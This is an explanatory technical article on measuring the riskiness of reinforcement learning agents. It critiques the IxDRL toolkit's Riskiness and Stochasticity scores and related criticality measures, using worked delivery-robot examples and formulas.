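# How the risk-taking of reinforcement learning agents is measured

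## Reinforcement learning agents and what risk means for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Researchers have trained agents to match or beat human experts at chess, Go and StarCraft II, and some are now used in industry. A trained agent picks an action at every step, and an observer usually cannot tell from its behaviour whether that step is trivial or could ruin the whole task.

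Several research groups have built scores that could supply such a sign. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) presents a toolkit of seven scores developed at SRI International, a research institute in California. Two of them, Riskiness and Stochasticity, are easy to misread because researchers in the field use "risk" to mean at least five different things.

### States, actions and values

At each time step the agent is in some state s. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the traffic around it. The agent takes an action a, such as turning into a street, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The outcome can depend partly on chance, so the same turn may lead to a clear road one day and a blocked one the next. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the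 current state and the action.

The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gets a slightly higher return by reaching the reward sooner.

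An agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The state value V(s) is the return expected from state s when the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Both are averages over possible outcomes, and ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising expected return does not necessarily prevent rare, large losses.

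Algorithms differ in which of these quantities they learn, which affects what an observer can measure afterwards. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly, so an observer can read its action probabilities. Value-based algorithms such as Q-learning estimate Q(s,a) for every action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate. Distributional algorithms learn the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, rather than only the mean as Q-learning does. Model-based algorithms learn to predict the next state and reward, and some train an ensemble of several such world models, each fitted to a different sample of the agent's experience. These families overlap; for example, soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robot control, learns both action probabilities and action values.

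Sequeira and Gervasio ran into these limits with their three test agents. Their agent for the Atari game Breakout learned distributions of returns, so they could compute a Stochasticity score for it but no score for unfamiliar situations. Their StarCraft II agent learned only a policy and a state value function, so they could compute neither. Only Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, yielded all seven scores, because its algorithm trained an ensemble of probabilistic world models. Engineers usually pick an algorithm because it learns the task well, but their choice also determines, perhaps without their noticing, which kinds of risk an operator can monitor.

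### Five things that "risk" can name

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin et al., 2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk in them.

Suppose the delivery robot can take two routes to the customer. The safe route always gives a return of 7.8. The short route crosses a railway line and gives a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its mean return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. A robot that maximizes its mean return takes the short route every time.

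"Risk" can mean the stakes of a decision, meaning how much depends on choosing the right action. IxDRL's Riskiness measures this as the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, or as a gap between action probabilities if the algorithm has no action values. At the junction, the gap in values is only 8 − 7.8 = 0.2. If one turning at a street corner certainly delivers the parcel, for a return of 8, and the other certainly ends in a canal, for a return of −10, the gap is 18, even though neither outcome involves chance.

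A high Riskiness score therefore describes how the agent values its situation and does not show that the agent likes risk. The formula for the value-based version does not include the action the agent then takes. Two robots that have learned the same action values get the same score at that corner, even if one always turns away from the canal and the other drives in.

Outcome stochasticity, by contrast, is how widely the return varies when the agent takes the same action in the same state. The safe route's return does not vary, while the short route's has a standard deviation of 6, and a robot that takes the short route ten times has a 65% chance of at least one bad ending. An operator who looked only at the gap of 0.2 would have no reason to watch this junction, even though one of its two routes could end in a severe loss. IxDRL measures the spread with its Stochasticity score, which it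 computes from the distribution of returns. Many authors call this kind of randomness aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the environment, and more data cannot remove it.

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make a similar distinction. A "domain risk" arises where an action ends badly but could, from the same state, have ended better, and a "policy risk" where a different action might have ended better than the one the policy chose. By their definition both routes at the junction are policy risks, because the short route can end at −10 when the safe one would have brought 7.8, and the safe route gives up a possible 10. They leave policy risks out of their catalogue of risk factors, partly because, they argue, every non-trivial problem contains them. That is a fair objection to a yes-or-no label, but a weaker one to a score like Riskiness, which measures the size of the difference.

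People also call an agent risky when it acts partly at random. This randomness, called action stochasticity, is a property of the policy and can vary while the routes stay the same. The common ε-greedy rule takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. With ε = 0.1, the robot takes the short route 95% of the time. The Boltzmann policy instead gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how even the choice is. With τ = 1, the robot takes the short route only 55% of the time, because the two values are so close. IxDRL's Confidence score would be high under the first rule and close to its minimum under the second.

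At the junction, the more random robot meets the bad ending on 5.5% of its trips, against 9.5% for the ε-greedy robot and 10% for one that never chooses at random. An operator who took low Confidence as a sign of danger would wrongly judge the safest of the three to be the most dangerous. Random choice can be dangerous in other settings, and García and Fernández note that ε-greedy exploration may crash a helicopter repeatedly.

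Risk can also mean uncertainty that comes from lack of experience, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it in the usual way, as uncertainty that arises from limited data and that further exploration can reduce. García and Fernández define risk itself in terms of experience. Their agent keeps a memory of past cases, and the risk of a state is 1 if the state is further than a set distance from every case in memory, and 0 otherwise. They contrast this with an earlier definition by Geibel and Wysotzki, who defined the risk of a state as the probability that the agent, following its policy, would end in an error state, one that involves damage or injury. If a robot knows the junction well and always takes the short route, its risk is 0.1 under Geibel and Wysotzki's definition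 (counting the bad ending as an error state) and 0 under García and Fernández's.

Inexperience also distorts the other measurements. A robot that has driven the short route five times has a 59% chance of never having encountered the bad ending. In that case, it would estimate the route's value at 10, the gap between the routes at 2.2, and the spread at zero. All three estimates would be wrong, and an operator could not tell from the figures alone.

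IxDRL's answer to inexperience is a score called Familiarity. The toolkit takes an ensemble of K world models, each trained on a random part of the agent's experience, and has every model predict the next state. It then compares the predictions pair by pair:

F = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the next state that model i predicts, d is a distance between 0 and 1 (the toolkit uses cosine distance), and the sum runs over all pairs i, j. If the models agree completely, F is 1. If five models disagree as much as possible, F is −0.6, because the sum includes each model's distance from itself, which is zero. The score therefore never reaches −1, the nominal minimum of IxDRL's scale, which matters when setting an alarm threshold.

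The score relies on models converging when they are trained on plenty of data and guessing differently when they have none. This works less well for rare events. If the robot's five trips all went smoothly, every model in the ensemble has seen only smooth trips and will probably predict another, so Familiarity will be high where the robot's experience is misleading. Ensembles remain a standard tool. *SHAPO* (2026) still lists them as the way to estimate epistemic uncertainty when the agent has no world model, and distributional methods as the way to do risk-sensitive control.

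The remaining sense of risk is a preference, like a gambler's, which the designer builds into the agent's goal. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues write the risk-sensitive goal as the expected return minus βω, where ω is a measure of risk and β is its weight. If ω is the standard deviation, the short route is worth 8 − 6β and the safe one 7.8, so the robot takes the safe route when β is above about 0.033. A negative β would make the robot favour a wider spread of returns. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, observe that the field's classical foundations leave out such preferences, and they train agents to maximise a chosen quantile of the return instead of its mean. At the junction, an agent that maximises the median return takes the short route (10 against 7.8), and one that maximises the 5th percentile takes the safe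 route (7.8 against −10). Conditional value at risk, the average return in, say, the worst 5% of cases, serves a similar purpose.

The robot's choice alone is weak evidence of its preference, because a robot indifferent to spread takes the short route for the extra 0.2, and a robot that seeks spread takes it too. None of IxDRL's seven scores measures preference.

### Where SRI's scores come from and whom they should help

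The work at SRI began with agents that store their values in a table, with one entry for each state and action. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) proposed searching an agent's history for moments worth showing to a person, including those when the agent might need the person's advice. They called these moments "interesting", a term from data mining.

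Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea with counts of the agent's visits to each state, the actions it took there, and the states that followed. They computed "execution certainty", the forerunner of Confidence, from the mix of actions, and "transition certainty", the forerunner of Stochasticity, from the mix of following states. Transition certainty and Stochasticity can disagree, because an action that leads at random to two equally good states has an uncertain transition but a certain return. The paper used rarely visited states where Familiarity is used now. It had no score for the stakes of a decision, though it discussed gaps between action values as a measure that other researchers had used to pick out important moments.

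Counting fails when the state is a camera image or a game screen, because the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) extended the method to agents that run on neural networks by taking the quantities directly from the networks. It described five scores, including riskiness. The 2023 toolkit paper set out all seven scores and gave each a nominal range from −1 to 1 at every time step.

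The three of the seven scores not yet described are Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity. Value is the agent's V(s), rescaled between the lowest and highest values in the recorded runs, and it shows how close the agent is to its goal by its own estimate. Goal Conduciveness is the slope of that value over the last few steps. Incongruity compares the value of the previous state with the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the new state, so it is nonzero when events turn out better or worse than the agent predicted. Sequeira and Gervasio designed the scores to be computed while the agent is running, but Value fits that aim awkwardly because rescaling it requires a range from earlier runs.

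Such scores are meant to reduce how much of an agent's behaviour a person has to watch. The 1,000 recorded runs of the StarCraft II agent came to about 1.6 million time steps, and Sequeira and Gervasio argued in 2020 that watching whole episodes is burdensome and mostly uninformative. With a score for each step, a person could skip the routine stretches and look where the agent is unsure or where a mistake would have serious consequences, then decide whether to take over, give advice or send the agent back for more training. In 2023 the toolkit was meant for designers with expert knowledge of reinforcement learning, and its developers were still exploring alerts for non-technical operators. They ran no user study of the new scores.

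## Formulas for riskiness, the stakes of a single decision

To score the stakes of a decision, a program has to reduce the values of all the available actions to a single number. Researchers have proposed at least four formulas: the best value minus the worst, the best minus the second best, the best minus the average, and the variance. If there are only two actions and their values differ by g, these formulas give g, g, g/2 and g²/4, so they all rank two-action decisions in the same order. With three or more actions the rankings can differ, and the choice of formula then determines which moments an operator gets to see.

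Suppose the delivery robot comes to a corner with three turnings. As before, a delivery is worth 8 and the canal −10, while a long detour is worth −1. Three such corners give these scores:

| Corner | Values of the turnings | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turning to avoid | 8, 8, −10 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 72 |
| One right turning | 8, −10, −10 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 72 |
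| One good, one poor, one disastrous | 8, −1, −10 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 54 |

### Scores computed from action values

Sequeira and Gervasio prefer the gap between the best and worst action values, max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a), for IxDRL's Riskiness because they want the score to reflect the "worst-case scenario" at each step. The formula requires a value for every action but uses only the highest and lowest, so it equals 18 at all three corners.

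The idea of ranking states by how much the choice of action matters is older than the toolkit. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied a teacher agent that can suggest actions to a student agent only a limited number of times. They tested several strategies for deciding when to give advice, using the driving puzzle Mountain Car and Pac-Man. The teacher is like an operator with limited attention, since advice is wasted in states where any action would work. One strategy from this line of research, importance advising, saves advice for states where the choice matters.

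The main weakness of the best-minus-worst gap is that, in practice, a disastrous action is nearly always available. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, give a car on an empty highway as an example of a state that is not critical, because it makes no difference whether the car speeds up a little or turns slightly. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, consider almost the same scene, a straight road without traffic, and point out that one might call the state critical because a sudden turn of the wheel could send the car into a wall. The two papers differ in which actions they count. If sharp turns are included, the gap is large at practically every moment of driving, and an operator who relied on it would be alerted almost constantly.

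Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one instead. They call a state critical if

max Q(s,a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s,a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold that the designer chooses. The left-hand side has an exact meaning. It is the expected loss of return if the agent takes one action at random, each being equally likely, and then goes back to its policy. (True criticality extends the same idea to n random actions in a row.) At the corner with one turning to avoid, the loss is 6. At the corner with one right turning it is 12, because a random choice is twice as likely to end in the canal.

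However, an average dilutes rare disasters. If the robot has ten actions, nine worth 8 and one worth −10, the score falls to 1.8. With a hundred actions, only one of them bad, it falls to 0.18, although the canal is still 18 worse than any other choice. The score also depends on how the designer lists the actions. Splitting "turn left" into ten slightly different left turns changes the average even though the robot's situation is the same.

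Spielberg and Azaria define criticality as the variability of the expected return across actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suggest estimating it with the variance of the action values. To speed up learning, their algorithm uses criticality to set how many steps ahead the agent looks when it updates its values. On a small map of branching roads, it found the best route after about 1,000 episodes, compared with about 6,000 for ordinary Q-learning. But they assigned the criticality by hand in that test (1 for junctions and end points, 0 elsewhere), so the result is not evidence that the variance is a good estimate.

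The variance is 72 both at the corner with one wrong turning and at the corner with one right turning, because squaring the deviations removes their direction. It is also diluted when most actions are harmless, as Spielberg and Azaria recognize. On their straight road, it may be low even though one of the actions hits the wall. For the robot, the variance is 81 if half of the actions end in the canal, 29 if one in ten does, and about 3 if one in a hundred does.

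They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. The score then depends on the agent's randomness as well as on the stakes. If the robot chooses between a street worth 8 and the canal at −10, the weighted variance is 81 when it picks the canal half of the time and 0.3 when it picks the canal once in a thousand times. A robot that always takes the same action gets a score of zero everywhere, even if that action is to drive into the canal. The weighted variance may help predict how erratic the results will be, but it is the wrong score for an operator who worries about a confident mistake.

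The remaining candidate is the action gap, the value of the best action minus that of the second best. Researchers introduced it to measure how hard it is to learn the best action. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, discusses it alongside the "maximal action gap", the largest best-minus-worst difference in any state, which in IxDRL's terms is the highest value-based Riskiness a task can produce. Earlier researchers had argued that learning is hard where either quantity is small, because the agent then has trouble telling a good action from a bad one. The action gap is a poor measure of stakes because it ignores every action below the second best. At the corner with two good turnings and a canal, it is zero however bad the canal is.

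### IxDRL's substitute for agents without action values

For agents without action values, Sequeira and Gervasio compute Riskiness from the policy's action probabilities:

R = 2(p₁ − p₂) − 1

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. The score is −1 when the top two actions are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain of one action. The formula already stood, with nearly the same explanation, in the toolkit's 2022 forerunner by Sequeira and colleagues.

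If a state has three actions with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the score is 2 × (0.50 − 0.49) − 1 = −0.98, almost the minimum. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 2 × (0.98 − 0.01) − 1 = 0.94, almost the maximum.

These results do not fit Sequeira and Gervasio's purpose for the measure. They concede that it will usually be close to Confidence, but expect it to help find situations in which one action is much less desirable than all the others, so that an operator can specify when the agent must never take it. The state with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 is such a situation, yet it gets one of the lowest possible scores. If the agent never takes one action and is equally likely to take each of the others, the score is −1 however many actions there are.

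Rescaling the result would not help, because the formula omits p₃ and all lower probabilities. With four actions, the probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.15) both give −0.8, although the agent never takes the fourth action in the first case and takes it 15% of the time in the second. Confidence uses all the probabilities and is better at what the measure is meant to do. It is −0.35 for (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and −1 for an even split among three actions, whereas the substitute gives −0.98 and −1.

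The substitute picks out states where the agent strongly prefers a single action. That can be useful, since a state with one right action and many wrong ones leaves little room for error, but an operator who wants a list of forbidden actions needs a different score.

It is also unclear which formula produced which of IxDRL's published results. Sequeira and Gervasio introduce the substitute by saying that they "use a policy-gradient algorithm". This was accurate in 2022, when the only test agent played StarCraft II, but it does not describe the 2023 Breakout agent, which learns distributions of action values and so could have used the preferred formula. SRI has published the toolkit's code, where readers can check how the program computed a Riskiness figure before interpreting it.

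Huang and colleagues mention another way to estimate Q(s,a) for an agent that has learned only a state value function. One can try each action for a single step, observe the reward and the next state, and add the discounted value of that state to the reward. This requires a good world model or a simulator that can return to the same state repeatedly, because a robot in the physical world cannot undo one action to try another.

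### Why probabilities can stand in for values

The substitute assumes that an agent's preferences among actions say something about the actions' values. There is one form of training for which this can be proved. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues used, the agent earns a bonus for acting randomly. Its policy maximizes the expected sum of

γᵗ [R + αH(π(·|s))]

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. Such an agent has a reason to act randomly where the choice makes little difference and to be decisive where it makes a large one.

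Consider a single state, and let Q(a) be the value of action a, including the entropy bonuses that the agent will earn later. The ideal policy chooses its probabilities so as to maximize

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log π(a)

on the condition that they add up to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so the derivative with respect to π(a) has to be the same number λ for every action:

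Q(a) − α log π(a) − α = λ

Solving for π(a) gives π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann policy again, with α as its temperature. Taking the logarithm for two actions a and b and subtracting removes Z:

Q(a) − Q(b) = α [log π(a) − log π(b)]

Under these conditions, an observer who knows the probabilities and α can recover every gap between action values.

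For the probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the gap between the best and worst actions is α log(0.50/0.01) = 3.91α. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is α log(0.98/0.01) = 4.58α. The stakes in the two states are nearly equal by IxDRL's preferred measure but at opposite ends of the scale by its substitute. The main reason is that the substitute compares the best action with the second best, and those gaps are 0.02α and 4.58α.

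The difference between the two states is real, though. The same equation, applied to Huang and colleagues' formula, puts the best action 1.31α above the average in the first state and 3.06α above it in the second. A random action would therefore lose more than twice as much in the second state, where only one action is good. That makes the second state more dangerous if the concern is random faults, but the two are almost equally dangerous if the concern is the worst possible action.

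The derivation also suggests a simple fix. For an agent trained this way, α(log p_max − log p_min) equals the best-minus-worst gap and can be computed without action values. However, the result depends heavily on the smallest probability. If the network outputs 0.001 for the worst action instead of 0.01, the estimated gap grows by 2.30α, and the agent will have taken that action so rarely that its experience gives little support for either figure.

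Differences between probabilities have the opposite problem, because they level off as the gap between the actions' values grows. When two actions' values differ by g, the substitute score equals 2 tanh(g/2α) − 1. The score is already 0.9998 at a gap of 10α, so a gap ten times as large barely raises it, and an operator could not use it to tell a serious mistake from a disastrous one.

### When the derivation fails

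The derivation fails if the training objective has no entropy bonus. The ideal policy then puts all its probability on the best action, whether that action is better by 0.2 or by 18. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary training can produce essentially deterministic policies, under which every state counts as critical. Any randomness left in such a policy comes from unfinished learning or exploration. Sequeira and Gervasio trained their StarCraft II agent with V-trace, an actor-critic algorithm, but do not report an entropy weight α, so the agent's probabilities cannot be converted into values.

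Even with the right objective, training only approximates the ideal policy. A network usually starts with nearly even probabilities and moves away from them with experience, so an even split in a rarely visited state may mean that the agent hasn't yet learned the difference between the actions. The form of the policy can also distort the measurement. Algorithms for robot control often use a bell curve over actions, which has only one peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the curve has to peak on one side, and the other then looks like a bad choice.

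As noted above, the values in the derivation also include later entropy bonuses. An action that leads to an open square with many equally good ways out gets a larger bonus, so the gaps that the equation recovers include differences in these bonuses as well as in return, though the effect is small when α is small.

Clipping causes another failure. A simulated motor typically accepts torques only within fixed limits, and the simulator cuts any larger command back to the limit. A policy can exploit this by spreading its commands widely beyond the limit. The commands then vary enough to earn the entropy bonus, but the motor receives the same maximum torque almost every time. Judged by its action probabilities, the agent seems indifferent between actions even though its behavior is nearly deterministic.

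Huang and colleagues found critical states computed from action values "more reliable" than those computed from the policy, and they attribute the difference to this kind of exploitation. They had both available because they trained their agents with soft actor-critic. They report the finding as an observation from practice, which is weaker evidence than a systematic comparison. Still, they trained their agents with the maximum-entropy objective, where the case for using probabilities is strongest. There is little reason to use the policy's probabilities if an algorithm provides action values.

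### Scale, continuous actions and simultaneous actions

Action values are measured in the units of the task's reward. If a designer doubles every reward, the best actions remain the same, but the gaps between action values double and the variance quadruples. A threshold of 5 that is sensible for one robot may therefore be meaningless for another.

The proposals leave the scaling or the threshold partly unspecified. Sequeira and Gervasio place all their scores on a scale from −1 to 1, but write the value-based form of Riskiness as an unscaled difference. Spielberg and Azaria require a scale from 0 to 1 but don't specify how to normalize. Huang and colleagues let the designer choose the threshold t.

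One could divide each gap by the range of values in the recorded runs, much as IxDRL rescales its Value score. If the robot's values run from −10 to 10, a gap of 18 becomes 0.9. But if a single run contains an accident elsewhere worth −190, the range grows to 200 and the same gap becomes 0.09, so the canal would no longer appear on the operator's screen.

Ranking the moments within a task avoids this. Sequeira and Gervasio do something similar when they look for "abnormal" time steps, whose scores lie far outside the middle half of all scores for that agent. Ranking suits an operator who can check only a few moments per run. It fails in a task where nearly every decision is dangerous, because none stands out. It also cannot show whether one agent's riskiest moment is worse than another's unless the rewards are in a common unit, such as money or the probability of an injury.

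Comparing the substitute across tasks is misleading, even though probabilities have no units, because the result depends on the training setting α. For example, when the values of two actions differ by 1, the ideal maximum-entropy policy gives a score of −0.08 with α = 1 and almost exactly 1 with α = 0.1, although the stakes are the same.

Continuous actions cause a different difficulty because there is no list of actions to compare. At every step, Hopper, the one-legged robot, sets three torques, each of which can take any value within a range. Huang and colleagues suggest dividing such ranges into discrete levels. Ten levels per joint give 1,000 combinations, and the program has to evaluate all of them at every step.

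The four value-based scores are not equally reliable when torques are discretised into a grid. The gap between the best and second-best actions shrinks towards zero as the grid gets finer, because the second-best action is then the neighbouring torque. The average and the variance stabilise as the grid gets finer, but they depend on how wide a range of torques the designer includes. The worst action often lies at the edge of the range, where the agent has probably had little practice, so the network's estimate of its value is mostly extrapolation.

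The probability-based substitute has no sensible meaning for a continuous policy, which assigns a density to each action. The two highest densities belong to points right next to each other at the peak, so the formula, taken literally, would always give −1. Sequeira and Gervasio list Riskiness among the scores for Hopper but give no formula for the continuous case. The Hopper agent used soft actor-critic, which learns action values, so the preferred form was at least possible.

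Sequeira and Gervasio's StarCraft II agent simultaneously gives a separate order to each of four types of unit. Each order can be to attack the nearest enemy unit of some type, move to one of nine places, or do nothing. Even without the attack orders, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible combinations. They therefore compute Riskiness for each type of unit and then add the mean of the four.

The mean can hide a high score for one unit type. If the score is 0.94 for the aircraft and −0.98 for each of the three other types, the mean is −0.50, which an operator could mistake for a calm moment. The highest of the four scores would make a better alarm. The agent also often has no units of some type, and the probabilities its policy then assigns to that type's orders don't affect the battle.

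Separate scores can also fail to reflect dangers that arise only from combinations of actions. Suppose two robot arms hold a tray. If both lift or both hold still, the result is worth 8. If only one lifts, the tray falls and the result is worth −10. If each arm is equally likely to lift or hold still, both actions are worth −1 on average for the other arm. The gap between the two actions is therefore zero for each arm, even though the gap between the best and worst combinations is 18.

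### When the agent's values are wrong, or its mistakes repeat

All of these scores use the agent's own estimates, which inexperience can distort. A robot that has never seen anything end in the canal may give the corner the lowest possible Riskiness, although the true gap is 18.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, describe the relation between gaps and errors more precisely for the case of two actions. When the gap is larger, choosing the wrong action loses more value, but the agent is less likely to confuse the two. Their method trains a policy to imitate the action with the highest estimated value and weights each error by the gap, so that the policy is most accurate where mistakes would lose the most value. They warn that treating all errors alike can lead to surprisingly bad policies.

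It follows from their argument that if no estimate is off by more than e, an agent that takes the action with the higher estimate can lose at most 2e by choosing the wrong one. The robot would lose 18 by driving into the canal, so it can make that mistake only if its estimate for at least one turning is off by 9 or more. When the estimates are accurate, then, the agent will probably get a decision with a high Riskiness score right. A mistake that loses a lot requires large errors in the estimates, and errors that large also make the score unreliable.

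Errors can also make a harmless state look risky, because the maximum tends to select the most overestimated action and the minimum the most underestimated one. If all actions are truly equal in value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the best and worst estimates averages about 3.1 for ten actions and about 5.0 for a hundred. The gap between the best estimate and the average is less sensitive, at about 1.5 for ten actions.

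Because such errors are possible, Huang and colleagues recommend that a person check which states the agent treats as critical before putting it to use. A self-driving car might not treat a red light as critical, or might treat braking as critical when there is plenty of room ahead, and in either case it has failed to learn something basic about driving. If a person accepts the agent anyway, they argue, she should take control in states that she considers critical and the agent does not. This is sound advice, but she has to judge each situation for herself, because the score does not flag the states where she is needed.

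Even with correct values, a gap measures the loss from only one wrong step, because it assumes that the agent returns to its policy straight afterwards. Denis objects to both the action gap and the maximal action gap because they measure the loss from departing from the best action "just once".

The difference can be large. Denis considers an agent that can stay where it is for a tiny reward or make a long, unrewarded journey to a place with a much larger one. Suppose the near reward is 0.1 per step, the distant reward is 1 per step, the journey takes 100 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. Leaving at once is worth 36.6, and waiting one step before leaving is worth 36.3, a gap of 0.27. Staying forever is worth 10. That is 26.6 less than leaving at once, a difference a hundred times as large as the gap.

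Denis instead proposes a "policy gap", the smallest difference in value between the agent's policy and any other policy that acts differently in the state. In this example it is 26.6, since the only alternative is to stay permanently. The policy gap accounts for repeated mistakes, but because it uses only the mildest alternative, it would still miss a single disastrous action among several good ones. Computing it also requires evaluating other policies, which is too slow for an alarm that must work during operation.

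Discounting can make even the policy gap small when a great deal depends on the decision. If the near reward were 0.366 per step, staying and leaving would have almost the same value, although the distant place gives nearly three times as much reward per step for as long as the agent stays there. In one of Denis's experiments, the discount factor was barely high enough to make the distant reward the better choice. The learning algorithm ended up choosing the near reward in all five runs, and the policy gap averaged less than 0.0005.

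Repeated mistakes are the more pressing problem for an operator, because the cause of one wrong action is often still present at the next step. If a faulty motor keeps the agent from leaving, the gap is 0.27 at every step, so an alarm set for large gaps never goes off while the loss builds up to 26.6.

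## Formulas for stochasticity, in outcomes and in action choice

A gap between action values is a difference between average returns, so it doesn't measure the danger of the short route over the railway line. A program can score the spread of outcomes directly only if the agent predicts the whole distribution of returns.

### How an agent predicts a distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the action value Q(s,a) with a random quantity Z(s,a), the return itself. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the equation that defines it:

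Z(s,a) = R + γZ(S′,A′)

Here R is the reward that follows the action, S′ is the next state and A′ is the next action. The equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The mean of Z(s,a) is Q(s,a), so learning the distribution still gives the expected return. It also distinguishes actions that have the same mean but different distributions, such as taking a guaranteed return of 8 and taking the short route.

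The designer has to choose a format for the distribution, because a network cannot output every possible one. In Sequeira and Gervasio's Breakout agent, the network gives each action a probability for each of 51 fixed values of the return between −10 and 10. These values are 0.4 apart if they are evenly spaced, as is usual. To learn from one step of play, the algorithm takes the distribution it currently predicts for the next state, multiplies all 51 values by γ, adds the reward, and moves its prediction for the previous state towards the result. The new values rarely match the fixed ones, so the algorithm splits the probability of each between the two nearest fixed values in a way that preserves the mean. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, for example, a value of 4 becomes 4.96, and the algorithm gives 60% of its probability to 4.8 and 40% to 5.2. It treats any return above 10 as 10.

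Other algorithms fix the probabilities and learn the values by predicting quantiles, such as the return that only 5% of trips fall below. Luo (2024), in *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk*, notes that these predictions can cross, so that the 10th percentile is higher than the 20th, and to prevent this fits a smooth curve that can only rise. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Value Flows*, argue that fixed values and a limited number of quantiles both miss the fine detail of the distribution. They train a flow model, which gradually turns simple random noise into samples of the return, and use it to find states where the return varies most.

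### From 51 probabilities to one score

IxDRL condenses the 51 probabilities with an index of dispersion that Robert Leik published in a sociology journal in 1966. Leik wanted to measure how far people agree when they answer on an ordered scale. The program first adds up the probabilities from the lowest value to the kth, which gives the cumulative probability cₖ. It then sets dₖ = cₖ if cₖ is at most 0.5, and dₖ = 1 − cₖ otherwise. With K values, the index is

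D = 2 Σ dₖ / (K − 1)

In *Leik*, part of a statistics package's documentation, Ruedin explains that D is 0 if all observations fall into one category and 1 if half of them lie at each extreme.

On an evenly spaced scale, D is twice the average distance of the return from its median, divided by the length of the scale. On the short route, the median return is 10 and one trip in ten ends 20 below it. The average distance is then 2, so D is 2 × 2/20 = 0.2.

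Sequeira and Gervasio then transform D and average the result over all the actions:

S = (1/|A|) Σ (1 − 4|D(Z(s,a)) − 0.5|)

The transformation is flawed because it gives a certain outcome the same score as an even split between the two extreme returns. A certain outcome has D = 0 and correctly scores 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1. If the return is −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75, every cumulative probability before the last is 0.25, so D is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum. If −10 and 10 are equally likely, every cumulative probability before the last is 0.5, so D is 1 and the score is again −1.

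The table sets these cases beside some others and beside three common measures of spread. Entropy is in natural units.

| Return | Leik's D | IxDRL score | Standard deviation | Entropy | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.6 or 8, equally likely | 0.02 | −0.92 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| −10 (1%) or 10 (99%) | 0.02 | −0.92 | 2.0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| −10 (10%) or 10 (90%) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 20 |
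| −10 (25%) or 10 (75%) | 0.5 | 1 | 8.7 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 0.5 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.69 | 10 |
| −10 or 10, equally likely | 1 | −1 | 10 | 0.69 | 20 |

Sequeira and Gervasio do not explain why the score should peak at D = 0.5. A possible reason, based on Ruedin's documentation, is that the midpoint of Leik's index, between agreement and polarization, tends towards 0.5 as the number of categories grows. With 51 equally likely values, D is 0.51 and the IxDRL score is 0.96. The formula therefore gives its highest scores to distributions about as dispersed as a flat one, which makes sense if "stochastic" means that any return is possible. It makes much less sense for an operator, who is unlikely to want an even chance of the best or worst possible return to score like a certain return.

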